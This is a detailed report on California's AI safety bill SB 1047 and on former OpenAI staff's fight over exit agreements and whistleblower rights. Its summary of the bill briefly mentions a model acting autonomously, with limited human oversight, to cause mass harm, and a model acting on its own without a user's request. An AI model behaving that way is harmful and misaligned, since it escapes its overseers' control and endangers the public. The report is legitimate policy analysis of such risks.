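# Former OpenAI employees' support for California's SB 1047 against their old employer

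## What SB 1047 was and how it moved through the legislature

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a bill that the California legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. It would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes such as a biological attack or the sabotage of a power grid. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, came out against the bill on 21 August 2024. The next day, two researchers who had resigned from the company, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, publicly urged the state to pass it, citing OpenAI's conduct as a reason.

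OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, safely and for everyone's benefit. In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, which had no legal force and included testing models before release. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, when Congress had passed no general law on AI safety. That May, at a summit in Seoul, a larger group of companies, including OpenAI, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from his office, Wiener said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made".

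### Covered models and critical harms

The bill applied to very few systems. The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines a covered model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and computing power that costs more than $100 million at market prices. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, or training it further on additional data, if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify.

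The cost test kept small firms out. Computing power gets cheaper, so a threshold in operations alone would in time have caught companies of modest size, as the think tank Brookings explains in *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024). The committee also doubted that any fixed number of operations would stay right for long, since a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day prove dangerous and one trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. The bill therefore let California's Government Operations Agency reset the operations thresholds by regulation from 2027, but not the $100 million floor. If the price of a 10^26 training run fell below that sum, the law would not cover new models of that size until the legislature amended it, even if they had proved dangerous.

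The bill defined a critical harm as any of the following, where a covered model caused it or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
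- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The word "ordinary" matters here. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, gives the example of a model that synthesises obscure virology papers so that someone can assemble and release a bioweapon. The papers may be public, but it takes an expert to put them together, and so the definition would still apply. (Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.)

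### What developers would have had to do

Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol, which was the core of the bill, had to describe how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm, what safeguards it would apply, and when it would order a full shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had complied. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and confidential information, and give the attorney general the full version on request. Beyond these requirements, companies decided what the protocol said.

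The shutdown duty covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled. This limit mattered to companies such as Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models and cannot shut down copies on other people's machines.

Before releasing a covered model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep records of the tests detailed enough for third parties to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

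The bill placed further duties on developers once a model was in use. From January 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the attorney general. The developer also had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it. Such incidents included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output), the failure of critical controls, and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. An event counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

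The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who were buying enough computing power to train a covered model. It protected employees who told the state about dangers, and it set out plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups.

The standard for most of these precautions was reasonable care, which Calvin defines as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. This is an old standard in negligence law, and Brookings points out that it already applied to AI developers before SB 1047. The bill added a list of factors for a court to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Because of the comparison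 with other companies, a careful industry would raise the standard for each developer, while a careless one might lower it.

### Penalties

The attorney general would have been the bill's main enforcer, with the power to bring civil suits. For a first violation, the main penalty could not exceed 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The cap for any later violation was 30 percent. For a model with $100 million of training compute, about the smallest the bill would have covered, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, they would have been $100 million and $300 million.

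This penalty was available only if the violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that released a model without ever writing a protocol would have broken the law, but it would not have owed this penalty if the violation caused no such harm and posed no imminent threat.

Brookings interprets the limit more broadly, saying the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. The bill's text is not quite that restrictive. The harm that triggers the penalty can be much smaller than a critical harm, and the bill lists damages and injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) separately, without the same condition. Even so, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury, a bar Calvin calls high but reachable. The state would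 have had only limited power to act before anything went wrong.

### Amendments and votes

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in its first full vote on 21 May 2024, according to *Votes*, a record kept by the legislative tracking service LegiScan. In June the Assembly's privacy committee rewrote several parts. It removed a clause that let developers exempt a model from most duties by certifying, before training it, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that no one could test a model that did not yet exist, and the committee agreed that the clause was confusing. Removing it meant that every covered model carried the full set of duties.

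Wiener made larger changes on 15 August, as the bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee. He gave up the Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have received developers' protocols and helped supervise the developers. Stakeholders had worried about the office's overhead. Its most important tasks went to the existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's rules. Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. Y Combinator, a startup investor, had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Brookings considers this a misrepresentation, because perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. It adds that perjury convictions are so rare that removing the penalty might not make much difference.

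The enforcement provisions changed more substantially. The June version allowed civil penalties even when no harm had occurred. On 23 July Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks proposing changes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Anthropic wanted the bill to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused and to move away from enforcement before any harm. Wiener adopted much of this, and Brookings judges that the change significantly weakened the bill's protections.

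He also replaced the standard of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The bill's earlier text stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, but critics, including researchers at Caltech, had read it as demanding proof that no use of a model could ever end in catastrophe, which nobody could supply. Brookings expects that the new wording would have led to somewhat less rigorous safety but more legal certainty.

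Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, which under the earlier version would have gone only to the state. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings would face civil penalties. Russell Wald, deputy director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance" and did little for academics and open-source developers.

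The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it, as did Elon Musk and the California council of the Service Employees International Union. Its opponents included OpenAI, Meta, Y Combinator, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, and trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. After the August amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this.

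Opponents objected mainly to the bill's design. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that it should have regulated high-risk uses instead of the technology itself, and that it made developers liable for what other people did with their models. The Chamber of Progress predicted that the rules would entrench the largest companies. The privacy committee had answered in June that the requirements were "not onerous", since they applied only above $100 million and broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. That answer has some force against the complaint about cost, at least for companies that did follow those procedures. It does not settle whether a model's size is a good guide to its danger, which the committee itself had doubts about.

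The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), though press counts from that day vary by a vote or more. The Senate had to vote again because of the amendments, and it approved them 30–9 on 29 August. Wiener's office announced the result as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Support in the Senate had barely changed since May, but votes against had grown from one to nine, even though most of the major changes to the bill since then had been concessions to industry. Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill.

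## How OpenAI staff lost trust in the company, May to July 2024

Many of OpenAI's safety staff left while SB 1047 was going through the legislature. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He described a slow, steady and uncoordinated exodus.

### The resignations of Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike

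William Saunders resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024 after three years there. In a short account posted under the name William S, he writes that he worked on the Alignment team, which later became the Superalignment team. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and the Superalignment team's task was to find ways to do this for systems far more capable than humans. Saunders first helped develop a technique in which one language model points out mistakes in another's output. He then used language models to explain what happens inside other models, and managed a team of four whose work led to an open-source tool called the "transformer debugger".

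At first Saunders gave no public reason for leaving. In July he told the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz that he "really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI". Tangermann writes in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* that Saunders had concluded that OpenAI was neglecting safety in pursuit of profit.

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance and safety, focusing on forecasting, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. He resigned in April 2024 and explained why in a statement on 4 June, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *OpenAI #8*. Kokotajlo had hoped that OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, "but OpenAI never made this pivot". He also told the New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Sam Altman, OpenAI's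 chief executive, to "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed.

The most prominent departures came in mid-May, when Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned within days of each other. They had co-led the Superalignment team. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which Saunders and Kokotajlo quoted in their August letter on SB 1047. Sutskever's farewell message was friendly and expressed confidence in the company.

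### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Few former employees had criticised OpenAI in public. On the day of Leike's post, the news site Vox published an explanation, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). It reported that the company asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them from ever criticising it. Those who refused could lose all their vested equity.

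The threat was serious because OpenAI employees often received most of their pay as equity, a share in the company's value. The equity vested, or became theirs, on a schedule set out in their contracts, and they generally thought of vested equity as money they had already earned. Since OpenAI was a private company, they could not sell it on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organised.

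OpenAI's paperwork for new employees required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested equity. A general release is usually just a waiver of legal claims, and few people thought much about the line. When they resigned, they found that OpenAI's version also contained the lifelong ban on criticism. They could lose their vested equity by refusing to sign the agreement or by breaking it later, and all they received for signing was the right to keep that equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

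OpenAI also gave people little time to decide. In two cases that Piper examined for a second article, the exit documents expired after seven days, and the company resisted when the employees asked for more time to get legal advice. A representative warned one of them that not signing "could impact your equity". After another former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed its approach and wrote that people who did not sign would be excluded from future tender offers. The former employee would still own the equity but might never be able to sell it.

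The agreement's confidentiality clause covered the agreement itself, so anyone who signed would break its terms by acknowledging that it existed. Former employees who signed could not explain their silence or warn colleagues who were thinking of leaving, and outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was quiet because they were satisfied with the company.

Kokotajlo could speak about the agreement because he had refused to sign it. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical. On 11 May he wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the equity he was giving up amounted to about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, although he was not yet sure what he would say. He could give his opinion of the company, but the confidentiality obligations he had accepted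 when he joined still barred him from revealing its internal information.

It is unclear whether the agreement would have held up in court, and an employee would have had to risk their equity to find out.

### OpenAI's retreat and what Altman knew

After Piper's first article appeared, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI's spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

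On 18 May Altman apologised on X. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Four days later, Piper published documents that cast doubt on these accounts. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity. These papers contained the 60-day rule. They also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and decide who could sell at tender offers. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the threat plainly, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

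Three senior executives had signed papers that contained the threat or put it into effect, though a signature does not prove that the signer read every clause. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for its rival Anthropic, made a stronger accusation in an April 2025 declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), Markov stated that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the practices and how involved he was in them.

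On 22 May 2024, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the non-disparagement agreements they had signed, unless both sides had promised not to disparage each other. It told former staff in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. Under those terms, Kokotajlo would keep the equity he had expected to lose.

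OpenAI did not make a similar promise about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it did not expect this to change. This did not address whether people who criticised OpenAI could sell. Altman's claim that the company had never taken back anyone's equity could be true even if it had used the threat of exclusion from sales to keep people quiet.

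More than 500 people may have signed the agreements, according to an estimate that AIWI cites, but only five have publicly confirmed that OpenAI released them. The gap proves little, as most people have no reason to announce their release. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. In July its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had been removing them from its severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. OpenAI's practice was unusual because it threatened equity that people had already earned.

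### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo welcomed OpenAI's change of policy, but he was troubled that the company had acted only under public pressure. On 4 June he and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), asking all advanced AI companies for broader commitments. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Kokotajlo, Saunders and three other former employees signed by name, while two more former employees and all four current ones signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher, endorsed the letter.

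Kokotajlo organised it with Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI in 2021. Saunders helped write it, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence*. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented the group without charge.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. They also argued that the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. Until governments provide it, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and confidentiality agreements stop them from doing so. The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

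1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate against such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
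4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explains how these principles might work in practice. He uses "trade secrets" to mean technical information that would help another organisation copy a company's systems. Confidential information is much broader and can include anything that is not public. Suppose a company's staff openly tell each other that they do not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. The third principle would allow an employee to disclose this outside the company, which would reveal no trade secrets but could break a confidentiality agreement.

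For the second principle, Saunders describes a system that simultaneously sends an anonymous report to every board member, a regulator and an outside body with technical expertise. A hotline that led to a single board member who could identify the caller would not be good enough.

The fourth principle was the most contentious. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, supported the spirit of the letter but thought this principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgement. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, Achiam warned that such disclosures could be dangerous in themselves and could damage the trust that had let lab employees talk openly about the risks of AI. He would have limited the principle to discussion that revealed nothing confidential.

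The letter's signatories did accept that people should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Saunders gives the example of an employee who reports a concern, hears nothing within the 30 days the company has set itself for a reply, and then tells a journalist as little confidential information as possible. Without an adequate process, however, employees could go to the public immediately, and the letter did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. Achiam's objection is persuasive on this point. Saunders himself describes the four requests as principles that would need more detail before anyone put them into practice.

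Nanda wrote that he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, his former employer. He signed because he thought any lab trying to build artificial general intelligence had to prove itself worthy of public trust, and he wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She pointed to its Integrity Line, a hotline for anonymous concerns that OpenAI had introduced that spring, and to a new Safety and Security Committee. An internal hotline alone would not satisfy the second principle, which also called for routes to regulators and an independent organisation.

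The letter's central legal claim was that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. For example, an employee who reports that a company has barely tested whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon may not be reporting a violation if no law requires the test. A law could fill this gap by requiring safety tests or by protecting reports of danger directly, and SB 1047 would have done both.

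### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June, one or more current or former OpenAI employees used existing law to challenge the agreements, filing a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. Their lawyer, Stephen M. Kohn, says in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) that he followed it with a letter to the SEC's chairman on 1 July. The whistleblowers remained anonymous, so there is no public basis for linking Saunders or Kokotajlo to the complaint.

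The complaint relied mainly on the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law. An SEC rule under the act forbids companies from hindering people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. Whistleblower Network News points out that the rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements broke securities law. They also had to give up the financial rewards Congress created for whistleblowers.

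This approach had an advantage over the open letter because the whistleblowers only had to show that the contracts were unlawful, not that any AI model was dangerous. But while a successful complaint could have helped people report possible violations of law to federal authorities, it would not have created a right to warn the public about risks that broke no law.

Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause and to fine OpenAI for each improper contract. He also wanted OpenAI to tell past and current employees about the violations and their right to report to the agency. By then OpenAI had withdrawn its non-disparagement terms, but Kohn cited a 2015 case in which the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR even though the company had agreed to correct its agreements.

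The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the complaint public on 13 July. One of the whistleblowers told the newspaper that AI companies could not build safe technology "if they shield themselves from scrutiny and dissent". Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that the company had already changed its exit process. Kohn said that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the agency has not publicly disclosed any action against OpenAI, so the allegations remain unproven.

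### Letters from Congress

The day before, the Post had reported that OpenAI rushed safety testing of its new model, GPT-4o, to meet a May launch date. A company representative admitted the team had "squeezed" the tests into a week. Staff said this fell short of OpenAI's own testing procedures, and the Post judged that it undermined the company's voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

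On 22 July, five U.S. senators (2024), led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman twelve questions. They asked how OpenAI planned to meet its commitments to the White House and whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release. They also asked whether it would stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements and give up any other terms that could punish critics, including the power to exclude people from tender offers.

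Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual (NDTV, 2024). He did not answer the senators' question about tender offers, but repeated that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so.

The senators had also asked about OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the Superalignment team's work. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the company had never delivered it. Kwon told the senators that OpenAI would keep its promise to give 20 percent to safety research over several years. The next day Altman described the commitment as at least 20 percent for "safety efforts across the entire company". This wording was looser than the original, since work on the safety of existing products could count towards the total.

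Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, pressed OpenAI on whether its staff could speak to the government. His aides had asked the company for its employment agreements twice in July, but it had not provided them by 1 August, according to the Press Herald (2024). In a letter to Altman that day, Grassley (2024) asked for the updated agreements and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He also asked how many times employees had asked permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, answered that the company's policy protected the right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local agency. She said OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May and had since updated its documents.

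Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) were not satisfied with assurances about policy. On 8 August they asked Altman how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had punished anyone for using it. They also asked whether the employee handbook, which allowed reports to the government, would override an employment agreement that conflicted with it. They set a deadline of 22 August and wrote that the answers would help them judge whether Congress needed to protect people who warned of harm from AI. OpenAI announced its opposition to SB 1047 on 21 August.

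## What the bill would have given whistleblowers

OpenAI told Congress that its own policy let staff take concerns to the government, but a company can change its policy at any time. Section 22607 of SB 1047 would have given employees a similar right by law, limited to concerns about the most serious risks.

Wiener told an Assembly hearing that whistleblower protections had been in the bill "since the very beginning", according to a transcript from CalMatters. They were narrow at first. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) describes a version in which employees could report only to the attorney general, and only if they had reason to believe that a developer was breaking the bill's rules. The analysis opens with the first paragraphs of the Right to Warn letter and notes that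 Wiener had agreed to expand the protections.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic committee chair, helped widen the bill's whistleblower protections. She argued that they should extend beyond the known risks of advanced AI because these systems might cause "harms that we cannot yet predict", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024). Meta, Microsoft and Google hardly mentioned this part of the bill in their long letters to lawmakers.

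### What the law already covered

California has had a general whistleblower law since 1984. *Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024) prohibits employers from punishing an employee for giving information to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. It also prohibits policies that prevent such disclosures. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation.

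The legislature and the courts have steadily broadened this law. Justice Liu (2023) recounts its history in the California Supreme Court's opinion in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* At first the law covered only reports to the government. In 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the legislature extended protection to employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. In 2013, it extended protection to reports made inside the company.

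The case before Liu concerned a bartender who had complained to a nightclub's owner about unpaid wages. The owner fired her and threatened to report her to immigration authorities. A lower court held that she had disclosed nothing, since the owner already knew about the wages. But the Supreme Court ruled that the law protects a report even if the recipient already knows of the violation.

Throughout these changes, the law protected employees only if they suspected a violation, a limit the Right to Warn letter had criticized.

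Section 1102.5 also does not protect employees when an employer acts against them for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. Much of what a safety researcher knows, such as how a company trained a model or how an unreleased model performed in tests, could count as a trade secret.

Other laws did not fill the gap. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*, written for the whistleblower law firm Katz Banks Kumin, Broad-Cavanagh (2024) points out that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects only people who work for publicly traded companies and their subsidiaries. OpenAI was private, and the act deals mainly with fraud and securities violations. California lets employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, but such a claim often depends on whether a statute prohibited the employer's conduct.

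### Who could report, and about what

Under Section 22607 of the bill's final text, developers of covered models and their contractors and subcontractors could not have prevented an employee from giving certain information to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, the state official who handles retaliation complaints. They also could not have retaliated against an employee who did so. The ban included "terms and conditions of employment" and attempts to enforce them, so a company could not have used a confidentiality agreement to block a report. Unlike Section 1102.5, Section 22607 made no exception for trade secrets.

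The bill's definition of an employee covered corporate officers and everyone who worked for a wage or salary, whatever their job. It also included contractors and unpaid advisers who helped assess or manage the risk of critical harm, such as a university biologist who advises a company on its tests without pay. SB 53, the 2025 successor law, covers only employees responsible for certain risk work, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

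The bill would have let employees report a breach of its safety duties, such as the duty to follow the company's own safety and security protocol. They could also have reported that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law".

SB 1047's main addition would have been protection for employees who told the state about a grave danger that broke no law, since California law gave them no protection. The bill's protection for employees who reported breaches of its safety duties would have added less. Once those duties became state law, Section 1102.5 would have protected employees who reported a breach to an official or a manager.

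The protection for reporting dangerous models would also have applied to models too small to count as covered models, which made the whistleblower section broader than the rest of the bill. But it would have protected only employees of companies that had developed at least one covered model. An OpenAI employee, for example, could have used it to report a dangerous small model only after OpenAI had trained a covered model.

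The drafting was also flawed. The bill defined a critical harm as one caused by a covered model or a derivative of one, so the words extending the danger ground to smaller models would, read literally, have had no effect. A court would probably have rejected that reading, since California courts prefer the interpretation that best reflects the legislature's purpose, as Liu explains. But a company could have raised the argument against an employee who had relied on those words.

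### Reporting inside the company

The bill would also have required developers to give employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. Employees could have used it if they believed in good faith that the company had broken the bill's safety rules or any other law, made false or materially misleading statements about its protocol, or failed to tell employees about known risks. Contractors' employees who worked on covered models would have had the same access.

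The bill would have required the company to update the whistleblower at least monthly on its investigation and any action taken. To do this without learning the person's identity, the company would have needed a two-way messaging system. It would also have had to share each report and its response with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except those whose conduct was in question, and keep the records for seven years.

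These rules provided part of the channel that the Right to Warn letter had requested, but they did not include an independent expert organisation. Reporting could also have been slow. OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a week. If an employee had complained about a launch like that, the company could have waited almost three months before telling the board.

The section's protection against retaliation was weaker for internal reports. It explicitly banned retaliation only for disclosures to the attorney general and the Labor Commissioner. The provision on internal reports mentions "protections against retaliation" but does not set them out. Employees who told a manager about a broken law could have relied on Section 1102.5, but those who reported a danger that broke no law would have had no such clear protection and might have been safer going straight to the attorney general.

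The bill would have required developers to tell everyone working on covered models about these rights. They could have displayed a notice in every workplace, given new employees the same information and periodically reminded remote workers. Alternatively, they could have sent all employees a written notice every year and made sure each one acknowledged it.

The section also prohibited false or materially misleading statements about the safety and security protocol, but only where they violated state competition law or another state law, so the prohibition added little to existing law. Employees could still have used the internal channel to report a misleading statement that broke no other law.

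### Court orders, penalties and publication

An employee who suffered retaliation could have asked a superior court for a temporary order, using the procedure that *Labor Code section 1102.61* already provided for Section 1102.5 cases. The law firm Goodwin's *California Retaliation Law Altered to Favor Employees* (2017) explains that the order can return an employee to their job during the investigation. The employee only has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. Goodwin warned employers that they might have to work alongside a reinstated employee for many months.

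*Section 1102.62* of the California Labor Code (2023) requires a judge deciding whether to grant an order to consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from asserting their rights. The order stays in force if the employer appeals, though the employer can still discipline or dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct.

The penalty for retaliation would have been small. The attorney general could have sought up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, the same as under Section 1102.5, and only if the retaliation also broke the Labor Code. Punishing someone for reporting a danger that broke no law probably would not have qualified, because Section 1102.5 did not cover such reports. The much larger penalties based on training costs required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also have sued for damages, which might have mattered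 more to a company with billions of dollars at stake.

The bill would have let the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner publish an employee's complaint or a summary of it, or send it to the governor, if they concluded that this would serve the public interest. Before publishing, they would have had to remove confidential information and anything likely to pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. Employees could not have required the state to publish their complaints.

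### An example: a skipped test

Suppose an engineer at an AI company learns that managers have cancelled a test of whether a new model can plan a cyberattack on a city's water supply, because they want to release the model on schedule. No existing law requires the test. The engineer reports the cancellation to the attorney general, and the company fires her.

As it stood in 2024, Section 1102.5 would have protected her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken a law. Breaking a voluntary commitment to the White House would not have counted. She would have needed to report a different violation, such as possible fraud if the company had told investors that it ran the test.

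Under SB 1047, the result would have depended on whether the model was a covered model. If it was, the company would have had to assess before release whether the model could cause a critical harm, and to follow its own protocol. Cancelling the test would probably have broken one or both of these rules, so a release that was legal without the bill would have been illegal under it. The engineer could have reported the breach and asked a court to give her job back. As Broad-Cavanagh notes, a reasonable belief that the company broke the rules would have been enough. The attorney general could then have demanded the full protocol and checked what the company had promised to test.

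If the model was too small to be covered, but the company had also developed a covered model, the engineer would have had to rely on the danger ground. This would have been harder, because a missing test does not by itself show that a model is dangerous. She would have needed further evidence, such as an earlier version's success at planning similar attacks.

Even with that evidence, her report might have achieved little. The bill would have protected her, but it would not have required the company to test the smaller model, and the attorney general could not have sued over the missing test. The state could have published the complaint or passed it to the governor. Helen Toner of Georgetown University made a related point at a Senate hearing in September 2024, saying that the need for whistleblower protections "goes hand in hand with other rules".

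At a company with no covered models, SB 1047 would have changed nothing for the engineer.

### Would it have helped Kokotajlo?

Kokotajlo cited the whistleblower protections as one reason he supported the bill, according to The Markup. They would have done little about the exit agreement he had refused to sign, which banned criticism of the company. Section 22607 covered only reports to two state offices, not LessWrong posts, newspaper interviews or open letters. The section would still have let OpenAI forbid public criticism, as long as the company did not stop employees from reporting to those offices.

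California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, lets workers speak about discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. SB 1047 contained no equivalent for AI risks.

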